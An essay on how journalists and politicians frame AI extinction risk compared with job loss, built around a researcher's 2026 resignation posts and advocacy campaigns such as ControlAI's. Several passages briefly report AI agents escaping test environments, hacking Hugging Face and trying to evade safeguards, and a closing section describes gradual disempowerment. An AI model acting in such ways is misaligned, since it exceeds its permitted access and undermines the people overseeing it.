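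Zai and colleagues can't say how often extinction came up, because they combined the hope that AI will bring a golden age and the fear that it will wipe people out into a single frame, "boon and bane". When scientists used this frame, they were more often hopeful than afraid. The study also gives a reason to be careful with automated sorting, because the human coders classed most articles about AI's economic effects as optimistic, while the computer model classed most as pessimistic. The model was much cruder than GPT-4o, but both had to judge tone and context without the training that the human coders received.

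These counts can't show whether a journalist softened a source's words. If a scientist tells a reporter that AI may kill everyone, and the reporter writes that it "poses serious risks", the article is counted in another category with no record of the change. The two GPT-4o studies are even further from the source's words, because the model sorted its own summaries of the harms. The counts also give a headline the same weight as a remark in the last paragraph. Nor can a percentage show whether there is too much or too little coverage, because that depends on how likely extinction is. Presumably Yann LeCun would find 7% too high and Eliezer Yudkowsky would find it far too low.

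### Why jobs make an easier story

Reporters have practical reasons to prefer stories about jobs. Governments publish employment figures every month and companies announce layoffs, so reporters regularly have a new number and a reason to publish it that day. A translator who has lost her clients can describe what happened, pose for a photograph and name people who will confirm it. A local reporter can ask whether the town's call centre will close. Employers, unions and economists will all comment, and they usually disagree, so the reporter can present more than one side.

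Human extinction from AI gives journalists very little of the material they usually build stories on. There are no victims to interview and no official statistics, only personal estimates that differ enormously. There is no local angle, because extinction would happen everywhere. Editors also can't verify the warnings. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) is among the bluntest news reports on the subject, but its editors still told readers that such warnings are "impossible to validate or appraise".

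The content analyses are consistent with this explanation. Nine in ten of the articles that Vicsek and colleagues read were mainly about the present, while extinction is a prediction. Zai and colleagues found that journalists themselves supplied 63% of the interpretations of AI in their sample, compared with 13% from business people and 12% from scientists, so coverage depends heavily on what reporters consider a story. They also describe the AI debate as event-driven, meaning that coverage rises when something happens and not because an election or a parliamentary vote is scheduled. Layoffs happen all the time, but the risk of extinction produces an event only when somebody signs a statement, publishes a book or resigns.

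Still, these habits can only be part of the explanation. Reporters in 2021 had the same deadlines and employment figures as reporters in 2024, but they hardly wrote about AI taking jobs. The habits probably began to favour jobs stories once readers could see AI doing paid work, which for most people was after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. This is an inference, since none of the four research teams asked journalists why they chose their subjects.

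### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Journalists had an event to cover on September 8, 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Coxon wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is over.

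Coxon gave no probability and didn't explain how AI would kill anyone. Most of the posts were about why the companies carry on. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, while those at Anthropic had, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and so they had to get there first. He thought this gamble "should not be launched from a private company's Slack". He was hopeful about agreements between American companies to slow down, which he thought had become easier to reach after an AI agent from OpenAI attacked the AI platform Hugging Face that summer. He added that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities. He also accused senior colleagues of softening their language for the press, which is relevant to the view that milder wording hides the danger.

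Coxon's main claim was about what other people believed, so it mattered a great deal whether they agreed. Within a day, Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and gave the estimate of more than 10% within a decade. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, pointed out that this was the person in charge of the work describing its state, not a leak or a disgruntled exit. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best, but also wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that developers believed their technology could cause human extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", possibly within a few years, and that the most senior staff were generally the most worried. Marks was speaking personally and not for the company, according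 to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*.

Support also came from outside Anthropic. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that Julie Steele, who works on safety at OpenAI, called for the industry to slow down, and that Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% was a "not unreasonable" estimate of the risk of extinction. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) quotes Dario Amodei as agreeing with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

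The Associated Press reported on September 9 that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight. Axios put the figure at over 110 million views that week. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, gave 150 million a little later, and paddo gave 169 million on September 13. These are counts of views, and one person can view a post more than once, so the number of people was smaller.

Earlier resignations over safety had drawn far less attention. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon's posts with those of two other researchers. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 drew about one million views in its first 48 hours. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million, though Lichtenberg, writing in September 2026, doesn't give the date of the count. Even if Leike's post took more than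 two years to reach that figure, Coxon's drew many times as many views in a single night.

### How the news worded it

Coxon's posts are public, so anyone can compare them with what journalists wrote, a comparison the content analyses could not make. Some journalists softened what Coxon wrote. For example, Huamani (2026) wrote in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, an Associated Press report that PBS published, that some of those developing AI believe it "could threaten human life" this decade.

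That sentence changes Coxon's wording in two ways. He had written about "the people building AI", which the report narrowed to "some" of them. This was reasonable caution, because he could not know what everyone in the industry believed. The report also replaced "kill us all" with "threaten human life", which could describe a faulty medical device. Its readers would have learned that Coxon was alarmed and thought the companies were gambling with people's lives, but not that he meant the death of everyone. The report didn't mention Hubinger's reply either.

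Headlines varied just as much. PBS's referred only to "the dangers of AI development". The next day, Fortune published an Associated Press report under a headline that began with Coxon's phrase, *'Gambling with our lives'*. The Next Web and Fortune's own reporter also used the phrase, which is frightening but doesn't specify how many lives are at stake. Axios' headline referred to AI killing "all humans".

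Reuters changed its wording within a day. On September 10, Courtney Rozen reported for Reuters that Coxon had gone public with concerns about "the technology escaping human control", and quoted Hubinger on killing all humans further down. Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026), published the following day, opened with warnings that AI could lead to "the extinction of the human race". Both wordings were accurate, because Coxon and Hubinger fear that people will lose control and then die, but the description of Coxon's concerns mentioned only the loss of control. Several outlets that reported the resignation used the plainest words available, so the press as a whole did not hide the claim, though how much of it readers saw depended on which report they read.

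### What politicians did with it

Rozen found the reaction in Congress broader than after earlier warnings by AI company staff. In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, Solender (2026) counted dozens of members, mostly Democrats, who called for urgent action. Representative Ted Lieu promoted his bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems, Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a special committee on AI, and Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session of Congress. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who in 2023 had interpreted Sam Altman's words about humanity's existence as a remark about jobs, wrote to Altman about reports that OpenAI's agents had tried to evade safeguards.

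Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican whose committee oversees the Commerce Department, called the risk "scary as hell". He was already working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) quotes Cruz describing it as a law on "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". People might build such weapons with AI's help, but Coxon and Hubinger had warned about superintelligence that nobody can control. Klobuchar spoke more vaguely of "the risks posed by AI systems". Within two days of one of the plainest warnings from anyone in the industry, the senators with the best chance of passing a law had replaced that danger with a different or unspecified one. However, Thune had told Reuters in July that he had been working on the legislation for some time, so Cruz may just have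 been describing a bill that was older than the posts.

Senator Bernie Sanders stayed closest to the original. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that AI's own builders "admit that it could threaten the future of humanity". He and Representative Greg Casar promised a bill "to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence altogether". The senators' remedies matched their descriptions of the problem, as Entman's account of framing would predict. But politicians can also describe a danger in whatever way suits the law they already want.

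People with more power over the agenda were less impressed. President Donald Trump said he had no such concerns. Republican leaders in Congress gave no sign of urgency, and the House had only four days of meetings left before the November elections. One senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, called the reaction a "doom loop" and said the free market, industry cooperation and engagement with government could limit any harm. The Pentagon was then in a court dispute with Anthropic and was moving classified work away from the company's models, so Michael was not a neutral judge of a warning from Anthropic's staff. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, wanted Anthropic to postpone its stock market listing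 until someone had investigated the claims.

In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 members of both houses of Parliament asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a ban proposed by Alex Sobel, a Labour MP. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach. *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning* (Koopman, 2026) reported that Coxon was invited to give evidence to Parliament. Three weeks later, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that ministers were still struggling to agree on how strict the rules should be and even on which risks they should cover.

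By early December, officials were again using milder language. On November 30, the Conservative MP David Reed asked whether the government had talked to the United States about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model, and about proposals to let the US government temporarily halt advanced AI development on safety grounds. Chris Elmore replied for the Foreign Office on December 3 (UK Parliament, *USA: Anthropic*, 2026). He wrote of "opportunities and risks" and "associated security risks", and said the prime minister would put AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain led the G20. He didn't say whether the two governments had discussed either matter. His promise to ensure that "humans remain in control" was the closest the reply came to Coxon's warning.

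Reed's question shows that more had happened since September than a burst of statements, though it doesn't show that Coxon caused it. It also shows that the power to halt dangerous AI development was still only proposed in the United States almost three months after he resigned.

### Why these posts spread so far

Coxon used plainer words than the people who had resigned before him. Leike had written that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and Sharma that "the world is in peril". Neither phrase mentions anyone dying, whereas Coxon's "kill us all" needs no explanation. Plain words may have helped Coxon a great deal, but they don't guarantee that a warning will be taken seriously. Reporters at the White House had laughed when they heard Yudkowsky's blunt warning in 2023.

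Perhaps people took notice because current staff agreed with Coxon. Axios judged that his warning became "vastly more explosive" when Hubinger backed it. That seems plausible, since readers could dismiss one unhappy former employee more easily than the head of alignment science at the same company. Coxon had also left two months before he would have received his Anthropic shares, which made it harder to accuse him of promoting them. But the posts passed 100 million views so quickly that the published totals can't show how many came before Hubinger's reply. In July 2026, more than 1,100 current employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, had already signed an open letter asking for tools to slow AI development deliberately. The letter drew much less attention, but it was about pacing rather than death, so Coxon's warning may have drawn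 more because it combined insiders with plain words.

Lichtenberg puts more weight on anger over data centres, the huge buildings of computers that run AI. When Hinton left Google in May 2023, hardly anyone objected to them. Opinion turned in February and March 2026, just as Sharma resigned, and by September large majorities of Americans opposed having one nearby. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year. People who already resented the industry may have been readier to believe the worst about it. This explanation fits the timing well, but it rests only on a correlation between two trends. Nobody has shown that the people who shared Coxon's posts were the ones worried about their electricity bills, and many X users live far from any disputed data centre.

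Lichtenberg also considers an availability cascade, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that spreads because people keep repeating it. People who see a claim several times in a day find it more believable because it is familiar, and they may repeat it without having learned anything new about AI, which makes it more familiar still. A small accident can start the process, such as a well-known account sharing a post at a busy hour, so one warning can spread much further than another that is nearly identical.

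A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one. If there was one in September, it gives no reason to think Coxon was wrong, but the 169 million views are not evidence that he was right. The explanation's weakness is that it would fit almost anything that becomes popular. It also explains why people come to believe something, while X counts only how often a post appears on a screen, and some of those views must have come from people who thought the post was nonsense.

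All of these causes could have contributed, and one episode can't show how much each did. Between Sharma's resignation and Coxon's, the words became plainer, current staff confirmed them, and the public turned against data centres. AI agents also broke out of their test environments and into real companies' systems, and Anthropic prepared for a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. With so many differences between two events, almost any of them can be made to look decisive. People also looked for causes only because these posts had spread, and nobody studies blunt warnings that are forgotten within an hour in the same way.

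Better data could narrow the possibilities. If Hubinger's support made the difference, hourly view counts should have jumped after the reply. If data centres did, people living near disputed sites should have shared the posts more than similar people elsewhere. To test the wording, researchers could describe the same resignation to randomly chosen groups, using Coxon's words for some and Leike's for others, and ask who would share it. A cascade is the hardest to test, because researchers would have to show the same post to many separate audiences and see whether it spread widely in only some of them.

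## The view that softer wording hides the danger

In a post quoted by Axios, Jacob Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers at AI companies "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that "the same people express fear privately". If this is true, the people who know most about AI are giving the public a milder account than they believe, and some of the vague language in hearings and interviews is euphemism.

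MIRI built its communications strategy on the same belief. The strategy, published in May 2024 by its communications manager, Gretta Duleba, aims to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Several people had advised her to be more diplomatic and to protect her credibility by not seeming weird. She replied that many organisations already worked this way, and that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private, "but in public, they say the watered-down version of the message". Her main reason for speaking bluntly was that MIRI wants such a large policy change. Politicians usually trade concessions until a bill is weak enough to pass, and she thought they would pass a strong enough law only if they understood that superintelligence would kill everyone, "including their children". She accepted that MIRI might be "discounted or uninvited in the short term".

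In 2023, MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, told US senators that human extinction was "the most likely outcome" of building smarter-than-human AI before solving alignment. He also told them that the AI that existed then posed no existential threat. A year later, MIRI still thought that few scientists were "candidly explaining this situation" to policymakers or the public.

In a 2025 MIRI essay, *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares argued from his experience at a dinner with an elected official. He encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest suggestion he heard was that future AIs might help Iran with nuclear material. The official answered that their own worries were "much bigger than that", and feared that superintelligence would wipe out humanity, in a process that could start in as little as three years. If the guests shared that fear,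 they had softened their message to the official unnecessarily.

Soares calls it cowardice to leave out the content, but not to state it politely. He thinks talk that leaves it out is "useless at best", because it distracts from the real problem, and harmful at worst, because listeners can tell that something is off.

### How silence sustains itself

On this view, a speaker who fears extinction but expects ridicule or fewer invitations for saying so will talk about cyberattacks or jobs instead. That expectation is reasonable, given that reporters laughed in the White House briefing room at the claim that AI could cause extinction. Listeners take the mild words as the speaker's real view because they have no other evidence of it. Soares adds that people are good at noticing embarrassment, so a speaker who mentions extinction as if it were shameful encourages listeners to treat it that way.

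Softer wording also affects other insiders, who each know their own fear but hear only what their colleagues say in public. Each concludes that few people share the fear and overestimates the risk of speaking up. Social psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, and it can last even when everyone in a group privately agrees.

Suppose ten advisers all believe that AI could kill everyone, and each is willing to say so once two others have. Nobody goes first, so each adviser sees nine colleagues who seem worried about fraud. If two of them speak anyway, the other eight will follow, so the silence could end quickly without anyone changing their mind about AI.

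This is why Duleba asked people who had known about the risk for years, and kept quiet, to bring it up with friends and family. It is also the idea behind a "preference cascade", in which people reveal hidden views in quick succession because others have. In *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (2026), Ishual recalls asking LessWrong readers to help start one in 2025. Ishual leads the Canadian work of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

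### What the wrong description costs

The last step in the argument links wording to policy. Suppose a government hears that advanced AI threatens jobs, and it pays to retrain everyone who loses one. Even if the plan works perfectly and a translator with no clients becomes an electrician, that person is in just as much danger as before if a company builds a system that nobody can shut down. Retraining helps with job loss by giving workers skills that employers want, but it doesn't give people a way to correct a machine they have lost control of.

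Stating the danger plainly leads people to consider different remedies. Axios compared Evan Hubinger's estimate to Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Nobody would respond to that warning by discussing job losses. Global News' *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026) describes a bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar that would punish violations with up to 20 years in prison, similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Such a sentence would be absurd for automating a call centre but is proportionate if the offence could kill everyone.

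A government can also err by banning superintelligence unnecessarily. A ban would delay whatever good the technology might do, and even MIRI thinks it would be tragic if humanity never built smarter-than-human AI. But unlike a ban, extinction can't be reversed, which is a good reason to want the danger described accurately if the chance of extinction isn't negligible. Yann LeCun and Michael I. Jordan think it is negligible, so in their view a government that worries about jobs has understood the situation correctly.

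Soares thinks that proposing too small a remedy also makes listeners doubt the warning. He had urged friends who were drafting SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, to be much more explicit about extinction and to demand strong rules. By his account, the bill ended up more or less requiring companies to file annual safety reports, and he asks why anyone who expected everybody to die would propose that. He notes that when Ted Cruz and JD Vance attacked AI regulation, Cruz said it would handicap the US in the race with China and Vance said it would benefit the largest companies. Soares took these objections to mean that politicians saw an attempt to regulate an ordinary industry and had not heard a warning about extinction.

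One of the bill's drafters drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly milder bill might have become law. Soares concedes that the episode doesn't settle the matter, because each of them could interpret it to fit what they already believed. Soares also makes the bill sound weaker than it was, since it would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. SB 53, which passed, covers loss of control without naming extinction.

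### What happened when ControlAI named extinction

ControlAI has tried plain speaking on a larger scale than anyone else. Its report on 2025 says it informs lawmakers "without mincing words". García Martínez (2025) describes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* how she briefed members of the UK Parliament and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures between late 2024 and May 2025. About 80% to 85% were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones". One in three of the lawmakers she met went on to support ControlAI's campaign statement in public.

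In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez recalls that the first staffers and MPs to see the statement agreed that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By February 2026, after 126 first briefings with parliamentarians, more than 100 had signed. The first ten were the hardest to get. Support then grew steadily until 40 or 50 had signed, and faster after that, as supporters introduced their colleagues and signing began to look less risky.

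The ten advisers would produce roughly this pattern, and it is some of the best evidence that silence leads to more silence. But García Martínez mentions other things that changed over the same months: emails from constituents, the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI progress. Any of these could have made later lawmakers easier to persuade.

The fullest outside assessment is by lgonza and a co-author, both members of Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that works with ControlAI. They counted 125 signatories by May 5, 2026, 93 of them in the Commons or the Lords. About 48.5% of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. They also compared the campaign with eight others in Britain and found that it had recruited about 94 lawmakers a year with roughly three staff. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on leaving the European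 Union, had signed up 87 MPs in about 12 months, with well-connected founders and a sympathetic press.

The assessment is not entirely an outside one, because some ControlAI staff founded Torchbearer Community and ControlAI commented on a draft. It discloses both connections, and it ends by recommending that donors give ControlAI more money. It also warns that signatures aren't policy and that some of these lawmakers might have reached the same view without a briefing. The 93 signatories at Westminster are only about 6% of the members of the two Houses, and people who agree to a 45-minute meeting about AI are probably more open to the subject than those who don't.

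The larger problem is that ControlAI didn't brief a similar group of lawmakers in milder words for comparison. The numbers show that naming extinction didn't ruin the campaign, but not that it worked better than talking about cyberattacks would have. Most of the lawmakers knew little about AI, so they may have been unconcerned because nobody had told them anything about it, rather than because insiders had misled them with mild words.

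The first sentence of ControlAI's statement reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority. The signatories themselves assert only that superintelligence "would compromise national and global security" and that Britain should regulate the most powerful systems. A lawmaker who thinks the scientists are exaggerating could honestly sign it. ControlAI got politicians to sign a statement containing the word "extinction", which is more than their colleagues had thought possible, but we can't tell from the signatures how many of them believe the claim.

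García Martínez also doesn't open her meetings by simply saying that AI poses an extinction risk. If she did, she explains, the lawmaker would ask "How so?", and she would have to prove it as a policy adviser nobody has heard of. Instead, she hands over the 2023 statement and watches the lawmaker read the signatories' names. Her method is candid, but it relies on the signatories' authority.

Some of the lawmakers have gone further than signing. Alex Sobel, who supports the campaign, proposed an amendment in March 2026 that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI models in an emergency. According to Stan, he introduced his bill to ban superintelligence on September 8. Coxon resigned that same day, and *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) was already describing bills in both Britain and the United States, so Coxon's posts can't have inspired Sobel's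 bill. ControlAI published a letter supporting the bill, signed by 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. In October, the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake was preparing to ask the Commons for limits on superintelligent AI and an international agreement to control it, according to *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026). The government still opposes Sobel's bill, and backbench bills of this kind rarely become law.

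The approach has had some success in Canada, where Ishual has briefed more than 135 lawmakers since July 2025 and over 40 parliamentarians publicly support a similar statement. In Washington, some advocates of narrower AI laws have found that meetings end quickly when they bring up a ban or a pause. Their listeners may be reacting to the remedy and not to the word "extinction", but a speaker who names the danger will soon have to say what should be done about it.

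### How private the fear is

Most of the evidence that insiders hide their fear is anecdotal. Coxon didn't name the executives or describe any particular conversation, Duleba didn't name the organisations, and Soares says he isn't free to share all the details of his dinners. All three were also arguing for a position. People also adjust their words in private. An official at dinner with Soares might exaggerate a fear to please him, just as a chief executive might play one down in public to please investors. Soares has heard a similar objection, that elected officials are probably saying what they think their supporters want to hear.

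His best evidence comes from his own book. Before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out, he and Eliezer Yudkowsky asked many people to endorse it. Most elected officials declined to comment. Some praised it privately, but none of the members of Congress who did would endorse it publicly. So several people said things in private that they would not say in public. However, they may have praised the book out of politeness, or admired its argument without expecting everyone to die.

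National security professionals were more forthcoming. Of the seven the authors approached, five praised the book strongly and one gave a qualified statement. This suggests that people with reputations to protect can accept blunt language, although Soares admits that most of the famous strangers he contacted did not reply and that most people working in AI declined to comment. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) report in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an update written a year after the book's publication, that Representative Brad Sherman held the book up in Congress in January 2026.

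Some testimony comes from people with less at stake. Axios wrote in September that its editors had been talking for months with dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI, who had sounded "increasingly spooked and concerned". Hubinger and Samuel Marks then confirmed Coxon's account of what AI developers believe, but they did so on X under their own names, which makes the fear better documented and also less hidden. The clearest case of softening is still Sam Altman's answer to the Senate in 2023, which doesn't depend on anyone's account of a private conversation.

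Altman's record also supports a second objection, that leaders have been open about the danger for years. He wrote about it in 2015, and in 2023 he, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed the extinction statement. García Martínez quotes the British politician Peter Kyle, who told a security conference in February 2025 that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and that it "must be avoided at all costs". Kyle renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute that month. These public warnings, and the fact that ControlAI's most persuasive document is a public statement signed by the industry's leaders, make it less likely that the industry and its regulators were trying to conceal the risk.

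Yet the lawmakers who read that document more than a year after its publication were often surprised. A public warning may not reach lawmakers, especially if the people who gave it don't repeat it. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026) describes how warnings of extinction seemed to be everywhere for a while, until people started using AI for work and birthday parties and "just stopped talking about the end of the world". An MP who first paid attention to AI in 2025 could easily have missed those warnings.

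So "hides" is too strong a word for the industry as a whole. A more defensible claim is that some leaders state the danger in blog posts and open letters, then use softer wording before lawmakers. Altman's first Senate hearing fits this description, but Amodei's doesn't, because he told the senators that his written testimony covered a threat to humanity.

Plain wording has not been enough on its own, either. After Coxon's resignation, Common Dreams reported complaints that Congress had heard warnings from several insiders and still failed to act. Duleba's strategy allows for this, since she wrote that politicians would act once they truly understood the danger, and they can hear a warning without understanding it. But this makes her prediction hard to test, because if lawmakers hear the full claim and do nothing, MIRI can say they haven't understood it yet, while a sceptic can say they understood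 it and didn't believe it.

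## The view that jobs and limited harms are the right place to start

Some people who think AI might kill everyone still choose to talk about something else first. In February 2026 the podcaster Liron Shapira advised people who make online videos about AI safety, and published the conversation as *Why I Started Doom Debates* (2026). One of them, Janet, who makes TikTok videos about work, put the chance of doom at 25% to 30%, but she takes viewers "from the tactical to the existential". Another, Inken, said that people who hear that everybody will die within two years "truly just scroll" past or get angry. Shapira, whose estimate is about 50%, told the group to know their audiences but to say openly that the probability is "insanely high".

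Campaign groups have published similar advice. Center for Humane Technology's *AI and the 2026 U.S. Midterms* suggests how candidates can talk about five problems, including job loss and the effects on children. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) draws on focus groups in which people turned a dial to show their reaction to each message as they heard it. Engagious recommends that speakers start with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then describe how an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and only after that raise future catastrophes. It found that this order worked with both conservative and liberal men and women.

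Others prefer a milder remedy than a ban. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, who praised Casar and Sanders for "taking superintelligence seriously" but wanted "a more measured approach." On the same day, Representative Ro Khanna spoke of "potential risks" and asked for an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards.

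### People act on what they can picture

Losing a job is easier to imagine than human extinction because people have seen colleagues laid off, and nobody has a comparable memory of extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) lists several other obstacles: people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth, and see nothing in extinction stories that refers to their own lives. The paper tested messages on 1,063 people. Jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. People can also accept that AI may cause extinction without being moved by it. In a 2026 poll described in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), 27% of American voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues.

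The message test is the best evidence for starting with jobs, but it doesn't show what people would support once they were mobilised. Someone who joins a campaign because of layoffs may leave when the government pays for retraining. Some polling on jobs may also overstate the message's appeal. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), a think tank's attack on a survey by Blue Rose Research, objects that the survey made people choose between helping workers and letting tech companies profit "while eliminating jobs". Few people would choose the second. The objection doesn't undermine the test of 1,063 people, which was a different survey.

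A familiar harm doesn't always alarm people, either. In March 2024, Anil Menon and a colleague, Zhang, told randomly chosen groups of Americans that AI would threaten jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, those given a near date were not significantly more alarmed than those given a distant one. The experiment varied only the date, so a vivid story about one laid-off worker might still have alarmed people.

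What people can picture also changes. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* appeared before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, thinks the break-in gave the public a tangible example of AI going rogue. If so, this argument now favours talking about loss of control early, alongside jobs.

### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on the reason

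People can want the same law for different reasons. The organisations behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, ControlAI and Pause AI. A teachers' union can want people to stay in charge of machines without estimating the risk of extinction. Opening with extinction might drive away members who find the idea absurd, but nearly all members can accept a message about human control.

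Such alliances can win votes. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, reports that voters in the November 2026 midterms passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres. Presumably some were worried about electricity bills and others about AI itself. But if a county turns away a data centre, the company can still try to build it elsewhere, so a rule that satisfies voters worried about bills may do nothing for those worried about extinction.

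Allies' reasons matter again when they have to settle the details. On September 15, Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, spoke at a Washington event arranged by the Future of Life Institute, which organised the declaration. Curi (2026) reports in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that they agreed that tech companies had too much power and that AI needed tougher rules. But Sanders wanted a treaty with China to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party.

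The United States needs China's cooperation if the danger is a superintelligence that would kill everyone wherever it was built, but cutting China off makes more sense if the danger is that a rival will get ahead. A coalition that never discusses its members' reasons will have trouble choosing between these policies. A long pause could also put construction workers and engineers out of work, which would divide members who joined to protect jobs from those who joined to prevent extinction. The coalition argument is therefore good for early steps such as inspections and outside testing, but much weaker for an international ban.

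### Warnings that give people nothing to do

Forlini mainly objected that Jacob Coxon's resignation posts were "more likely to create anxiety than change". Coxon named no project to shut down, no leader who should resign and no new law, and he offered no documents to support his account. A friend of Forlini's who covers arts and culture asked what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse", and Forlini thought everyone should be asking that.

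The complaint is partly unfair, because Coxon had written about a slowdown and a possible temporary ban. But only companies and governments can bring those about, so there was still nothing an arts reporter could do. Shapira had the same difficulty when one of the video makers asked what viewers should do. He mentioned writing to Congress, protesting and sharing his show, but admitted he didn't know which would make the most difference.

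*UK Compass*, which tested five policy messages on British audiences, found that the most persuasive ones named who was responsible and what should be done. A warning about extinction can do this as easily as one about jobs, and ControlAI's warning already includes a statement to sign. A warning about job losses that offers no policy could make people feel just as helpless. Forlini's objection is a good reason to add a demand to a warning, but not to change its subject. Coxon may have come to agree. Curi (2026), in *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI*, reported that he would join Sanders and Bannon at the Washington event, a week after his posts.

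### Predictions that fail

If humanity survives to 2030, many people will remember Coxon's warning as a false alarm, even though "could kill us all" allows for survival. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade has the same problem. If the true figure is only slightly above 10%, he will most likely live to hear people say he was wrong. If extinction did happen, nobody would be left to say the forecasters were right. Leaving out the date avoids this problem, but it also removes the reason to act this year.

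This is a real disadvantage of talking about extinction, but forecasts about jobs can fail too. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a Senate speech from February 25, Sanders (2026) quoted Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, as saying that AI would fully automate most white-collar work "within the next 12 to 18 months". Counting from the speech, that period ends in August 2027. If most accountants and lawyers are still working then, Sanders's opponents will find it easy to use the forecast against him.

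One advantage of starting with jobs is that evidence arrives along the way. Sanders also cited a Stanford study that found a 16% relative decline in employment among younger workers in occupations exposed to AI. A forecast of mass unemployment can be partly right, and the public can watch the figures and adjust. For extinction, the nearest equivalent is evidence about steps towards it, such as whether AI systems escape their developers' control. MIRI avoids the problem of dates by making its forecast conditional on somebody building superintelligence, though a sceptic can reply that this makes the forecast very hard to prove wrong.

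### How losing jobs could lead to losing control

Mass unemployment would be a disaster even if AI never threatened anyone's life, so a politician who talks about it isn't using a euphemism for extinction. Shapero's *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers* quotes Sanders asking how anyone could "throw millions of people out on the street" without a plan. In his February speech, he asked how people without an income would feed their families, and said that work also gives people purpose and connection to others.

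Some researchers go further and argue that job loss could be the beginning of an existential catastrophe. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose influence over their societies without an AI attack or a single great leap in capabilities. Companies would replace workers with AI, and then replace the people who make economic decisions. This would affect more than wages, since economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. A government that relies on income tax, for example, has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated. That reason would weaken if most of its revenue came from AI companies. AI could also come to produce most of a society's culture and run most of its administration, until voters and workers had no practical way to change course.

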